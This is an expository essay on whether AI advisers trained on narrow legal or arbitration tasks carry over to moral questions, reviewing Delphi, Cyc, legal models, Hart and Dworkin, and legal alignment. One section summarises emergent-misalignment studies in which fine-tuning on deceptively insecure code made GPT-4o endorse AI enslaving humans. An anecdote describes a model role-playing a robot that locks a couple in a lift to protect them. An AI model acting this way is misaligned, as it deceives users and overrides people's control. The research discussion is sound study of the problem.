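Construction disputes are a good starting field for this strategy because they tend to repeat the same patterns of late work, defects and unpaid invoices, and Posner thinks AI handles recurring patterns of fact very effectively. Deciding cases on documents also avoids having to judge whether a witness is telling the truth, which Linna and Linna expect language models to do badly. But two invoices can still contradict each other, and someone then has to apply the rules on which side must prove its claim. Letting the parties correct the summary helps here, because they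 know the facts best and can catch a misunderstanding before any reasoning depends on it.

The human review is harder to assess. The two judges whose staff used AI also had the final say over their orders, and errors got through. An arbitrator must be willing to rework a well-written draft, although much of the saving comes from not doing so. To show that the review works, the association could publish how often arbitrators change the outcome, or put deliberate errors in test drafts and count how many the reviewers find.

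At the launch, the association planned to extend the system to other industries and to larger claims. Mistakes would cost more in larger construction claims, but the type of question would be much the same. Extending the system to employment disputes would be a bigger step, even with the same model and review, because those cases often depend on conflicting accounts of a conversation and on words such as "fair" and "reasonable".

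## Does skill gained in one field carry over to another?

If the arbitration association extends its AI arbitrator from construction to employment disputes, it will be putting new questions to a system that already works in one field. Researchers can test whether extension in this second sense succeeds by training a system on one kind of question, asking it another kind, and comparing its answers with those of a similar system that never had the training. They have run versions of this test with moral judgements, legal texts and mathematics, with mixed results.

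### Toy blocks and everyday life

The classic warning is SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970 that could discuss a set of coloured blocks in ordinary English. A user could tell it to put a pyramid on a red cube, or ask about the biggest cylinder that was not on the table (The Universe of Discourse, *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds*, 2026). Researchers called such a setting a micro-world. According to Dreyfus's lecture notes (1998), there was optimism at the time that people could duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds. This was an early version of the strategy of starting in one field and then extending to others.

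Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued for decades that the plan could not work, in papers that include *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981). Part of his argument is that the programmer of a micro-world decides beforehand which few features could matter, so the program never has to work out what is relevant. Dreyfus says programmers used micro-worlds to avoid this problem. Outside the micro-world, nobody has selected the relevant features in advance. One proposed solution was to store a "frame" for each typical situation, listing the facts that usually matter in it. But the program must then recognise which frame fits, and it seems to need another frame to do that, and so on without end.

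Dreyfus also argued that words lose their meaning in a micro-world. A SHRDLU user could say that she owned certain blocks and then ask whether she owned a particular box, and the program could answer by applying what she had typed. But someone who owns a thing can sell it, lend it, or object when somebody takes it, and none of this happens among toy blocks. He concluded that micro-worlds are pieces cut out of everyday life, not worlds of their own. They depend on the rest of everyday life for their meaning, so joining many together would not restore what the programmers had left out.

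The argument applies quite well to a hand-written tenancy program. Its rules can use the word "home" correctly throughout but contain nothing about why it matters that the tenant's children go to school nearby. Adding programs for employment and family law would not provide this everyday understanding. JusticeBot works without it because its users supply it themselves.

However, predictions that a method will never extend can also be wrong. Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* recounts how critics in the 1960s and 1970s said that both symbol-manipulating programs and neural networks, which learn from examples, could solve easy problems but gave no reason to think they would cope with real-world complexity. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks could not do certain simple things without becoming absurdly large. Most of the field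 took this to be the end of neural networks, although the proof did not cover networks with more layers, which include today's language models.

### Writing down the background

One reply to Dreyfus is that the missing background consists of facts, which people can write down. Doug Lenat began doing this in 1984 with a project called Cyc. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that a "person-century" of work had by then produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written statements of common sense. He expected this manual stage to end. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recounts his prediction that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading texts and conducting its own experiments.

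Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc could infer that they knew each other. A program containing only financial rules would have missed this. Common sense made Cyc's specialist knowledge more useful, but for each new application its staff still interviewed experts and read documents, much as the builders of legal advisers did.

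Lenat's prediction did not come true. Liu, in *Cyc*, estimates that the project produced 30 million rules over 40 years, using 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Lenat's figures for 1995 work out at about 10,000 statements per person-year, and Liu's at about 15,000 over the whole project. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of entry, but the rate should have risen far more if Cyc had begun to teach itself. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Liu also criticises the company behind Cyc for secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much the breadth of Cyc's knowledge helped with any particular job.

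### Delphi and the case for starting broad

Delphi covered a broad range of everyday morality from the start and learned from examples. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put it online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe its training in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They started with a language model already trained on a large amount of text and, to some extent, on common-sense questions. They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements by crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. GenEth, by contrast, derived its rule about driving from six cases.

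A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. It labels ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but acceptable if the two have just had a fight. It labels mowing the lawn late at night as bad, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations like these, adding or changing details to see whether the verdict would change appropriately. Delphi was right about 88.7% of them. GPT-3, a general model of the time, scored 72.6% when given 30 worked examples.

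The claim that broad training itself helps comes partly from the press. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reported that Delphi's accuracy "dropped significantly" when its developers removed examples that seemed unrelated to a given situation. Yejin Choi, who led the work, told GeekWire that Delphi lost its ability to reason when they trained it only on simple cases. If so, an adviser on evictions might also need to learn about seemingly unrelated subjects, such as phone calls and lawnmowers.

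The experiment behind this claim was more limited. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained only on simple examples with one trained on a random 1% of all the examples. The team classed an example as simple if it contained no words such as "after", "but" and "when", which often introduce further details. About 7% of the training examples met this test. The model trained on these roughly 97,000 simple examples scored 87.1%, and the model trained on roughly 14,000 mixed ones scored 89.7%.

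The model with a seventh of the data did better, but only by 2.6 percentage points. The model trained on simple cases made about a quarter more mistakes, which is a real drop in performance but far from a loss of the ability to reason. It was also at a disadvantage, because most of the test situations were presumably complex, like most of the collection. One could even read its score of 87.1% as successful carry-over, since it had learned from bare actions and was judging actions in context.

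The experiment also did not test whether examples about phone calls help with evictions, because it removed complicated cases on every subject. Such a test would have to remove the examples about phone calls and then ask about evictions. The result still suggests that people who want to begin with simple cases on which everyone agrees, as casuistry recommends, should include some complicated cases early, even if this means having fewer cases overall.

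Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence of carry-over. The team gave 100 examples of hate speech and harmless speech to Delphi and to two similar models that had not had its moral training. On new examples from the same batch, all three scored between 86 and 87 on a scale that counts both missed cases and false alarms. On later batches, which people had designed to be harder, Delphi scored 67.6 and the other two scored 62.3 and 56.1. Moral training seems to have helped only when the material changed. But Delphi's training had included judgements about offensive online posts, so the task was not entirely new to it.

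### Where Delphi went wrong

Members of the public soon found mistakes. The Japan Times (2021) reports that Delphi told the psychologist Joseph Austerweil he should kill one person to save 100 others, but not to save 101. GeekWire reports that Delphi rejected genocide but accepted it "if it makes everybody happy". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* found that Delphi considered it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Delphi's developers also admitted that it had trouble with unlawful acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

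Delphi's mistakes show that a language model can answer one question correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong. A person who answered correctly about saving 100 people would almost never change the answer for 101. We tend to assume that someone who gets a question right understands the reason and would get similar questions right too, but this assumption can fail for a language model. Delphi is an old system, and current models may well avoid these particular errors, but anyone testing an adviser should still vary the questions slightly to see whether the answers stay consistent.

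GeekWire reported that Delphi was 92.1% accurate in the laboratory and a little over 80% accurate in public use, so its error rate more than doubled. Public use was an unusually hard test because many visitors were trying to trip the system up, but a public adviser has to expect such users. People also asked questions far from everyday manners. When GeekWire's reporter asked whether universal healthcare should be a basic human right, Delphi answered that it should, and nothing in the system distinguished this question from one about a phone call.

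By 2025, Jiang and colleagues had compared Delphi with newer models. Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, while GPT-4, given no worked examples, matched them 79.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that general training does not fully teach a model to predict people's moral judgements. However, the comparison favours Delphi because its training data came from the same collection as the test, and so included examples of how these crowdworkers judge and phrase their verdicts. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may also be cases where a sensible person would disagree with the crowdworkers.

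Most of those workers were educated white Americans, and this affects how well Delphi does elsewhere. For example, it classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The team also asked Delphi whether 213 groups of people had various human rights, and its answers denied a right in 1.3% of cases, most often to people who were poor or homeless. More training on judgements about social justice reduced this to 0.7%.

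Another version combines Delphi with ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that best fits both. It did 3.7% better on morally extreme questions and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. So even after Delphi had trained on 1.7 million examples, the rules still helped on extreme questions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions.

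### Do legal specialists do better at law?

Anyone building a legal adviser has to decide whether to train a model on law or use a general one. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) trained versions of BERT, a small language model from Google, on American court decisions. In one test, the models had to choose which of five statements gave the holding of a cited case, meaning the rule the court decided on. Legal training raised the score by about seven points. It helped much less when the task was easy or did not resemble court decisions.

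Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2024) found a larger advantage in *Lawma*. They collected 260 classification tasks, such as identifying the type of issue in an American appeal. A small general model with some extra training on these tasks beat GPT-4 on almost all of them, usually by at least ten percentage points. A few hundred labelled examples were often enough. In a later version of the paper, the small models also beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

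The labels in tasks like these follow the conventions of a particular database, and extra training teaches such conventions well. Delphi's lead over GPT-4 has much the same explanation. Advising the landlord is different, since nobody has labelled thousands of examples of good advice about her situation. General models can also be excellent at legal tasks without special training, as GPT-5 was in the car accident experiment.

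Results in medicine, the other common starting field, are less favourable to specialist models. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. When each model had three worked examples, the medical version was better in 12.1% of the comparisons and worse in 38.2%, with no clear difference in the rest. Jeong and colleagues chose the best instructions for each model separately. Otherwise, a medical model could have looked better only because the instructions suited it.

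Specialised training therefore seems most useful for a well-defined task with an answer key. For open questions, it makes sense for a developer to test the general model first. These studies tested models only on law or medicine, so they do not show whether legal training improves a model's moral advice.

### From questions with answers to questions without them

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for mathematics and code. If the skill carries over, practising on questions with known answers could make an adviser better at questions without them, which is close to the aim of starting with one field.

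Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether skill in mathematics carries over to other fields in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much in other areas. In a controlled experiment, they then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematical problems, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating written solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement generally improved in other fields too, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

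The way a model learns a narrow subject can therefore matter as much as the subject. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards approaches the model already had and changes little else, while imitation pulls it towards someone else's style of writing. This counts against the obvious way to train a legal adviser, which is to have the model copy thousands of good legal answers. However, the other fields in this study were subjects like science, coding and planning, where answers are usually easy to mark.

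Moral reasoning is harder to mark, but *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to do it. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think good reasoning should include or avoid. The points, more than 23,000 in all, cover things like noticing who is affected and weighing the drawbacks of each option. A model can reach any of several conclusions and still score highly. Neither a model's size nor its scores on mathematics, code and science tests predicted how well it did.

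This result is a reason to be cautious about inferring moral skill from skill at checkable tasks. It doesn't prove that training on such tasks is useless for ethics, because the models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics. To settle that, someone would have to run the same model through these scenarios before and after the training, as Huan and colleagues did with their own tests.

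Some parts of reasoning probably carry over. A model that has learned to check its steps may notice that the landlord's two reasons for eviction contradict each other, or that she has overlooked the option of an order for punctual payment. It is less clear how practice in mathematics could teach a model how much the children's schooling should count. A mistaken step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, which the checking program catches, but a moral argument can be consistent and still give far too little weight to somebody's interests.

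DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, used automatic checks to train it on mathematics and code. Rather than rely on those skills carrying over, it added a training stage in which other models scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Those scores reflect what people prefer, so developers must still decide whose judgement to use for tasks that can't be checked automatically.

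### Narrow training that changed everything else

The clearest example of narrow training with broad effects is a harmful one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for coding help, in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not tell the user. None of the examples involved ethics or politics.

The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what someone should do when bored. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions that left plenty of room for such answers, it gave them about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50%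 in some models.

Comparison models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user.

Later work supports this reading. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found similar effects when they trained models on bad advice in narrow fields, including health and law (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They also found internal patterns of activity that seem to correspond to types of character. One pattern was strongest when the model read text by or about morally dubious people. Strengthening it made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better.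 Further training on a few hundred good examples largely undid the effects of the bad advice.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then asked why the change spreads, since a model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and stay the same otherwise. They managed this only by penalizing changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to the general change, which fitted the examples more efficiently, was more stable, and was apparently simpler for the model to learn than giving bad advice on medicine alone.

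The tenancy adviser's developers could therefore change its moral advice without intending to. Suppose they tune it on letters from landlords' lawyers, some of which mislead tenants about their rights. The model might learn to mislead as well as learning tenancy law. That risk would presumably be much smaller if the letters explained the tenants' rights honestly. This is a reason to test a tuned model outside its field as well, even if its operator never plans to let it answer questions there.

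Good conduct may spread in the same way, so that an adviser trained to be fair and careful about leases becomes fairer and more careful about everything, but these experiments don't show that. A few hundred good examples repaired damaged models, which is mildly encouraging, but they only restored the models' earlier behavior. The original GPT-4o already gave acceptable answers to the test questions, so the experiments had no room to show an improvement on it.

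### Can a language model start narrow?

Unlike an expert system, which starts narrow, a language model has usually been trained on text about nearly everything before anyone tunes it for law. *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, by Leong, sketches a plan of this kind for an adviser that imitates wise people. The model would train first on text from across the internet, then on cleaner text, then on serious material such as published philosophy, and finally on the words of the people chosen for it to imitate. Leong calls the plan a rough draft and his assessments "hot-takes", so the paper is not evidence that the plan would work. But developers generally build specialised models in a similar way, starting broad and narrowing afterwards.

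Delphi's results suggest that the first, broad stage of training contributes a lot. When trained on only 0.1% of the moral examples, about a thousand, the model matched the crowdworkers' judgements 86.9% of the time, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them. A thousand short examples could hardly teach a model what funerals, lawnmowers and lactose intolerance are, so most of that knowledge must have come from its earlier training. The examples mainly taught it to express a judgement in the required form.

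This partly answers Dreyfus. Nobody has to describe the everyday world to a language model piece by piece, because the model starts with an enormous number of descriptions of it. That doesn't settle whether the model understands the world, and Delphi's answer about the 101 people suggests that a system can have read a great deal and still miss something obvious.

Zheng and colleagues trained one version of BERT on legal texts alone. It could pick out a court's holding, but it could not advise a landlord in conversation. Its training texts still covered more than legal doctrine, because court decisions also describe families, jobs, injuries and broken promises.

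When developers say that a modern adviser started with tenancy law, they are usually describing how they tuned and tested it and which questions they allowed, and hardly ever what the model knows. If they later let it discuss the ethics of eviction and it does well, the legal stage may have contributed little. They could find out by putting the same moral questions to the general model they built it from. If the two do equally well, the adviser learned nothing about ethics from the work on tenancy law, though the developers did learn how to test an adviser.

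## What changes when the question is moral rather than legal?

Comparing a legal adviser with the general model behind it on moral questions requires someone to mark their answers. Marking is easier in law, where a tribunal can decide whether a landlord may end a lease. This is one of several differences between legal and moral questions that affect how a team can build, test or use an adviser.

### Authority, sources and deadlines

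Suppose the landlord files a claim, and the judge finds that seven late payments were frequent and caused the landlord serious harm. Once the time for an appeal has passed, the tenant has to leave, even if she still thinks, perhaps rightly, that the judge was wrong. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a court's decision can be final and still be mistaken. Developers who check an adviser against tribunal decisions are therefore checking it against answers that are final and usually, but not always, correct.

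Nobody can settle the moral question in this way. If a panel of ethicists told the landlord that the eviction would be wrong, she could reasonably ask whether the panel was right, and she would have to look at its reasons to find out. Developers who need ground truth for moral questions usually rely on agreement instead, as the Andersons did with ethicists and Delphi's team did with crowdworkers. If a hundred thoughtful people who know the facts think the eviction is cruel, the landlord should take that as evidence that it is wrong, but their agreement doesn't make it wrong in the way that a judge's order ends the lease.

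Legal systems also have rules about what counts as law, which Kolt and colleagues, following Hart, call secondary rules. A developer can use these rules to identify the documents an adviser on Quebec tenancies needs. There is no such list for the moral question. It could matter that the tenant's employer pays her late, that the landlord has a mortgage, or that the landlord once told the family they could stay as long as they liked, though that remark may have no legal effect. A tester can mark a legal answer as incomplete if it leaves out article 1971, but has to make a moral judgement to say that a moral answer is incomplete because it ignores the remark.

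The law also works to deadlines. Claims expire if nobody brings them in time, and a tribunal has to decide the claims it receives. New legislation takes effect on a known date, so a developer can check whether the adviser is up to date. The landlord, by contrast, could evict the family in March and still owe them an apology ten years later. But she has to decide what to do about this month's rent, so a moral adviser cannot wait for philosophers to agree. It could at least point out which options are easier to undo. If asking for punctual payment turns out to be a mistake, she can change her mind, but if she evicts the family, she probably can't give them their home back.

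### Lawful wrongs and unlawful kindnesses

The law permits many things that people ought not to do. A landlord may be entitled to file a claim against a tenant in the week the tenant's mother dies, but most of us would think badly of her if she did it without a pressing reason. Forbidding every unkind act by law would require a great deal of intrusive policing, which is a good reason to leave some wrongs legal.

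The law also forbids some acts that would do no harm in a particular case. Quebec landlords may not demand a deposit against unpaid rent. This tenant might gladly pay one to keep her home, and both sides might be better off. The rule still makes sense because, without it, many landlords would demand deposits from people who could not afford them. Kolt and colleagues give the example of speeding in a medical emergency, which the public and lawmakers tacitly accept.

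An AI legal adviser that applied its legal habits to ethical questions could make two opposite mistakes. It might treat a landlord's right to evict a tenant as a sufficient reason to evict, or treat a technical breach as a serious wrong. Testers would need examples of both, because questions on which law and ethics agree would not reveal either mistake.

### Taking an adviser's word for it

If a housing lawyer tells the landlord that the limit is three weeks, she can believe and act on that without knowing why the legislature chose three. Few people would criticise her for it. But suppose she evicts the family because an adviser told her it was the right thing to do, and when the tenant asks why, she can only repeat that the adviser said so. Many philosophers think something has gone wrong here, even if the advice was correct. They call relying on advice in this way moral deference, and they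 disagree about what is wrong with it.

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that we should aim for moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs. Someone who understands why an eviction would be wrong can explain it, recognise the same reasons in a different case, and act for those reasons, while someone who only takes another person's word for it may not be able to do any of this. David Enoch, who defends moral deference, replies that other people bear the risk of our moral mistakes. If the landlord knows a friend's judgement is better than hers but follows her own anyway, she accepts a greater risk of wronging the tenant for the sake of her own moral development.

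Enoch's point seems strong when a third party has a lot to lose. The tenant presumably cares more about keeping her home than about whether her landlord understands why she should keep it. But his argument requires the landlord to know that the adviser's judgement is better than hers. To show that, a developer needs moral questions with reliable answers, which brings back the problem of marking. Until someone solves it, the safer design is an adviser that gives reasons the landlord can assess for herself. A legal adviser should give reasons too, mainly to help the user check the answer, but in ethics the reasons may be most of the advice's value.

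### Is there a boundary at all?

So far we have assumed that we can tell legal questions from moral ones. Hart and his American critic Ronald Dworkin disagreed about whether we can, and this matters a good deal for the strategy of starting with law.

Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that all general words have a core of settled meaning and an area of doubt around it. This is the open texture that JusticeBot runs into with "frequently". In the area of doubt, existing law does not supply an answer, so the judge has to use discretion, perhaps choosing on moral or social grounds, and in doing so makes a little new law. On this view, the Code may contain no right answer to whether four late payments count as frequent.

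Dworkin thought that law contains principles as well as rules, and that these principles guide judges even when the rules don't settle a case. One of his examples is the 1889 New York case Riggs v Palmer. A young man had murdered his grandfather, who had left him property in a valid will. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin later argued that a judge should look for the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. To decide whether four late payments are frequent, the judge would have to ask what justifies letting landlords end leases for lateness, and how that weighs against the security of a tenant's home. This is partly a moral question, and Dworkin believed such questions normally have right answers.

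If Hart is right, a legal adviser can answer the questions that settled law decides and stop answering where the settled law ends, as Anne Gardner's contract program was meant to do. Beyond that point, it can report how judges have used their discretion. This gives the first stage of the strategy a clear limit, but it also means that success within that limit is weak evidence of moral skill.

If Dworkin is right, a competent legal adviser is already doing ethics, so extending it to moral questions looks like a smaller step. The rigid rule-following that Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o might then be a defect in its legal reasoning as well as a lack of compassion. But law also becomes a less safe field to start in, because its appeal was that people could check the answers without first agreeing about morality, and on Dworkin's view they can't do that in a hard case. The cases that are easiest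 to mark, such as the one about the three-week limit, exercise the adviser's moral judgement least, so it would be a mistake to claim that the same cases are both easy to check and good preparation for ethics.

Even on Dworkin's view, a judge's moral reasoning has to fit a record of past decisions. The landlord's private decision doesn't have to, so she can't use such a record to rule out answers. An adviser could also predict how a Dworkinian judge would decide without making any moral judgement of its own, much as the value-based legal models infer how courts rank purposes.

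Some laws contain explicit moral standards, whichever philosopher is right. Under Article 7 of the Civil Code of Quebec, nobody may exercise a right in order to injure another person, or in an excessive and unreasonable way. If the landlord is using the late payments as a pretext to punish the tenant for complaining about the heating, her motives may matter legally as well as morally. This is compatible with Hart's account, since a legislature may choose to write moral standards into the law. The boundary between legal and moral questions probably falls within tenancy law, where counting days is clearly a legal question but deciding what is "unreasonable" is close to a moral one.

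Kolt and colleagues deliberately leave the dispute open and look for useful methods in both traditions. They think AI systems can already learn something from reasoning by analogy with decided cases. They are less confident about Dworkin's approach, because it requires moral reasoning that they think AI systems cannot yet do well.

### Could law carry an adviser towards ethics?

The strongest argument for using law as a route to ethics comes from Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*. Nay starts from the problem that nobody can list in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation. An AI system therefore has to learn from a limited set of examples and apply them to situations nobody foresaw, which raises the question of whose examples to use.

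Developers could base an AI's moral judgments on their own beliefs, on surveys, or on people who label situations as ethical or unethical, as Delphi's crowdworkers did. Nay objects that none of these sources has an authoritative way to combine the views of people who disagree. Democracies do this by making, interpreting and amending laws. A researcher who is unsure what the law requires can look for a court opinion or, failing that, ask legal experts. Nay admits that law combines people's preferences imperfectly, because it partly reflects who has held political power. But he considers it the most legitimate record of a society's values that a computer could learn from.

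No contract covers everything that might happen, so courts fill the gaps with standards such as "reasonable". Nay thinks an AI system could learn these standards from the many cases that apply them and use them in new situations. His main example is fiduciary duty, which requires people such as trustees and investment advisers to put someone else's interests before their own.

Kolt and colleagues develop this idea into a research programme called legal alignment. A system could follow the content of the law, use legal methods to interpret its instructions, or borrow legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a client. The tenancy adviser could use all three. If the landlord asks how to drive the tenant out by cutting off the heating, the adviser should refuse to help because that is illegal. If its instructions say "be fair to both sides", it could interpret them by looking at earlier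 cases and at the purpose of the instruction. And if the company behind the adviser earns a fee each time a flat changes hands, the rules on conflicts of interest suggest that the adviser should tell the landlord about the fee.

All this would make a better adviser, but whether that adviser could answer the moral question depends on how well the argument can be defended against three objections.

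Laws can be unjust, and Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. The system then needs a way to recognise such laws, which it cannot get simply by learning what the law says. Landlords in much of North America could once lawfully turn tenants away because of their race, and an adviser that had learned its values from the law of that time would have treated this as acceptable. Kolt and colleagues consider appealing to international human rights law when domestic law violates it. That law is written down and would catch the worst cases, but it would help less with their harder example, a lawful tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through politics. They also warn that a system free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law.

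Organised interests can also capture the law. Kolt and colleagues mention research on how businesses can end up shaping the laws meant to control them. Landlords may have an association with lawyers and lobbyists, while tenants are busy and scattered, although tenants also have votes and often outnumber landlords. The rules on eviction may reflect which side was better organised when the legislature wrote them. This objection weakens Nay's argument without refuting it, because he claims only that law is better than the alternatives. A company that writes its own list of values for a model has interests too, and citizens have fewer ways to challenge that list than to challenge a law.

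For the landlord, the most serious objection is that law doesn't cover most of private life. Kolt and colleagues accept that law contains only a small part of a community's values and is the wrong tool for many areas. Nay himself quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who says that the parties to a contract have no general obligation to take care of each other. A lease is a contract, so contract law mostly doesn't answer the landlord's moral question, which is largely how far she should take care of the tenant anyway. Fiduciary duty would not fill this gap, because an adviser with a duty of loyalty to the landlord would have to put her interests ahead of the tenant's.

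Legal records also come mostly from relationships that have already broken down. A tribunal has no record of the landlord who rings her tenant, hears about the employer and agrees to wait a few days. An adviser that learned about late rent only from decided cases would have seen very few examples of people resolving the problem themselves.

The content of the law can therefore give an adviser only the minimum that Kolt and colleagues claim it provides, though legal methods may be useful beyond that.

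### Reading an AI system's rules like statutes

The methods may be the most promising part, because researchers can try them on rules that no legislature wrote. Some AI companies train models with written principles. In one technique, constitutional AI, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers. The principles are often as vague as anything in a statute. In one demonstration, GPT-4 played a robot that operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. In the scenario, it locked a couple in the lift during an epidemic to protect them, then later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there risked more harm.

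*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and asked five other language models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that replies must clearly recognise a right to equality, this happened more than 85% of the time. The paper then tested whether legal methods could reduce this sort of uncertainty.

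They next told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods based on those judges use for statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, tested on 5,000 conversations, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no method to follow. But no single method worked for every rule, and for some rules only a few of the twelve reduced disagreement.

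He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules, as a legislature or a government agency might. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged the conversations twelve times, once with each method of interpretation. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the twelve judgements says that a reply complies, and the rest say it does not, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

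This is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split six to six. A split of eleven to one gives about 0.41. The table shows the averages for the five rules they rewrote.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Do not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | Respect | Do not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
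| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect | Contain nothing that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements in consistency, but in the first three rows the new wording replaces a requirement to do something with a requirement to avoid something. Most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with torture. A reply about a recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but readers could disagree about whether it "opposes" torture. Much of the disagreement may therefore have disappeared because the new rule requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, so others may find this worry exaggerated.

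Suppose the adviser must "respect" a tenant's family, and it recommends a lawful eviction in the middle of the school year. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it has followed the rule. If the rule says only that the adviser must not "infringe" the family's rights, they will probably agree that it complied, but the tenant's children are no better off. He et al. acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author wanted, and that people sometimes have good reasons to value ambiguity. Legal methods can help an adviser apply a moral rule consistently, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is good.

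### An adviser that works from the user's own values

Another way to handle the lack of moral authority is to let the user supply the values. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose this in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. The ideal observer in the title comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral claims in terms of how a fully informed, impartial and consistent observer would react to them. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would be similarly impartial and consistent, but it would take its principles from the user. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

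The argument begins with everyday failures. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. Her values are right by her own standards, but she lacks the time and information to act on them. The adviser would ask her what she cares about, gather the relevant facts, and rank the options by how well they meet her standards.

A landlord might say that she wants to keep families in their homes where she can, but must not miss a mortgage payment. The adviser notices that the rent always arrives a few days after the tenant's wages, so it suggests moving the due date. This is good advice, and the adviser doesn't need a theory of justice to give it. The landlord can also catch some mistakes more easily, by checking whether the advice fits what she said she wanted.

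The advice may also surprise her. If she says she always wants to do the most good overall, the adviser might tell her to cancel the debt because the tenant needs the money more. She could then cancel some of it, or decide her principle was too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit, since people improve their moral views by adjusting their principles and judgements until the two fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

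The adviser runs into difficulty with a landlord whose only stated value is her income. It may tell her to evict the family and let the flat to someone richer, and by her standards that may be correct. Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts build in some basic filters so that the adviser never recommends, for example, killing or stealing. A lawful eviction would pass such a filter. A filter that stopped harsh evictions would require experts to agree on which evictions are too harsh, and the Andersons' method has the same problem outside medicine. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser might suggest other values and eventually become something of a persuader. That might do the selfish landlord good, but the advice would then no longer rest on her own values.

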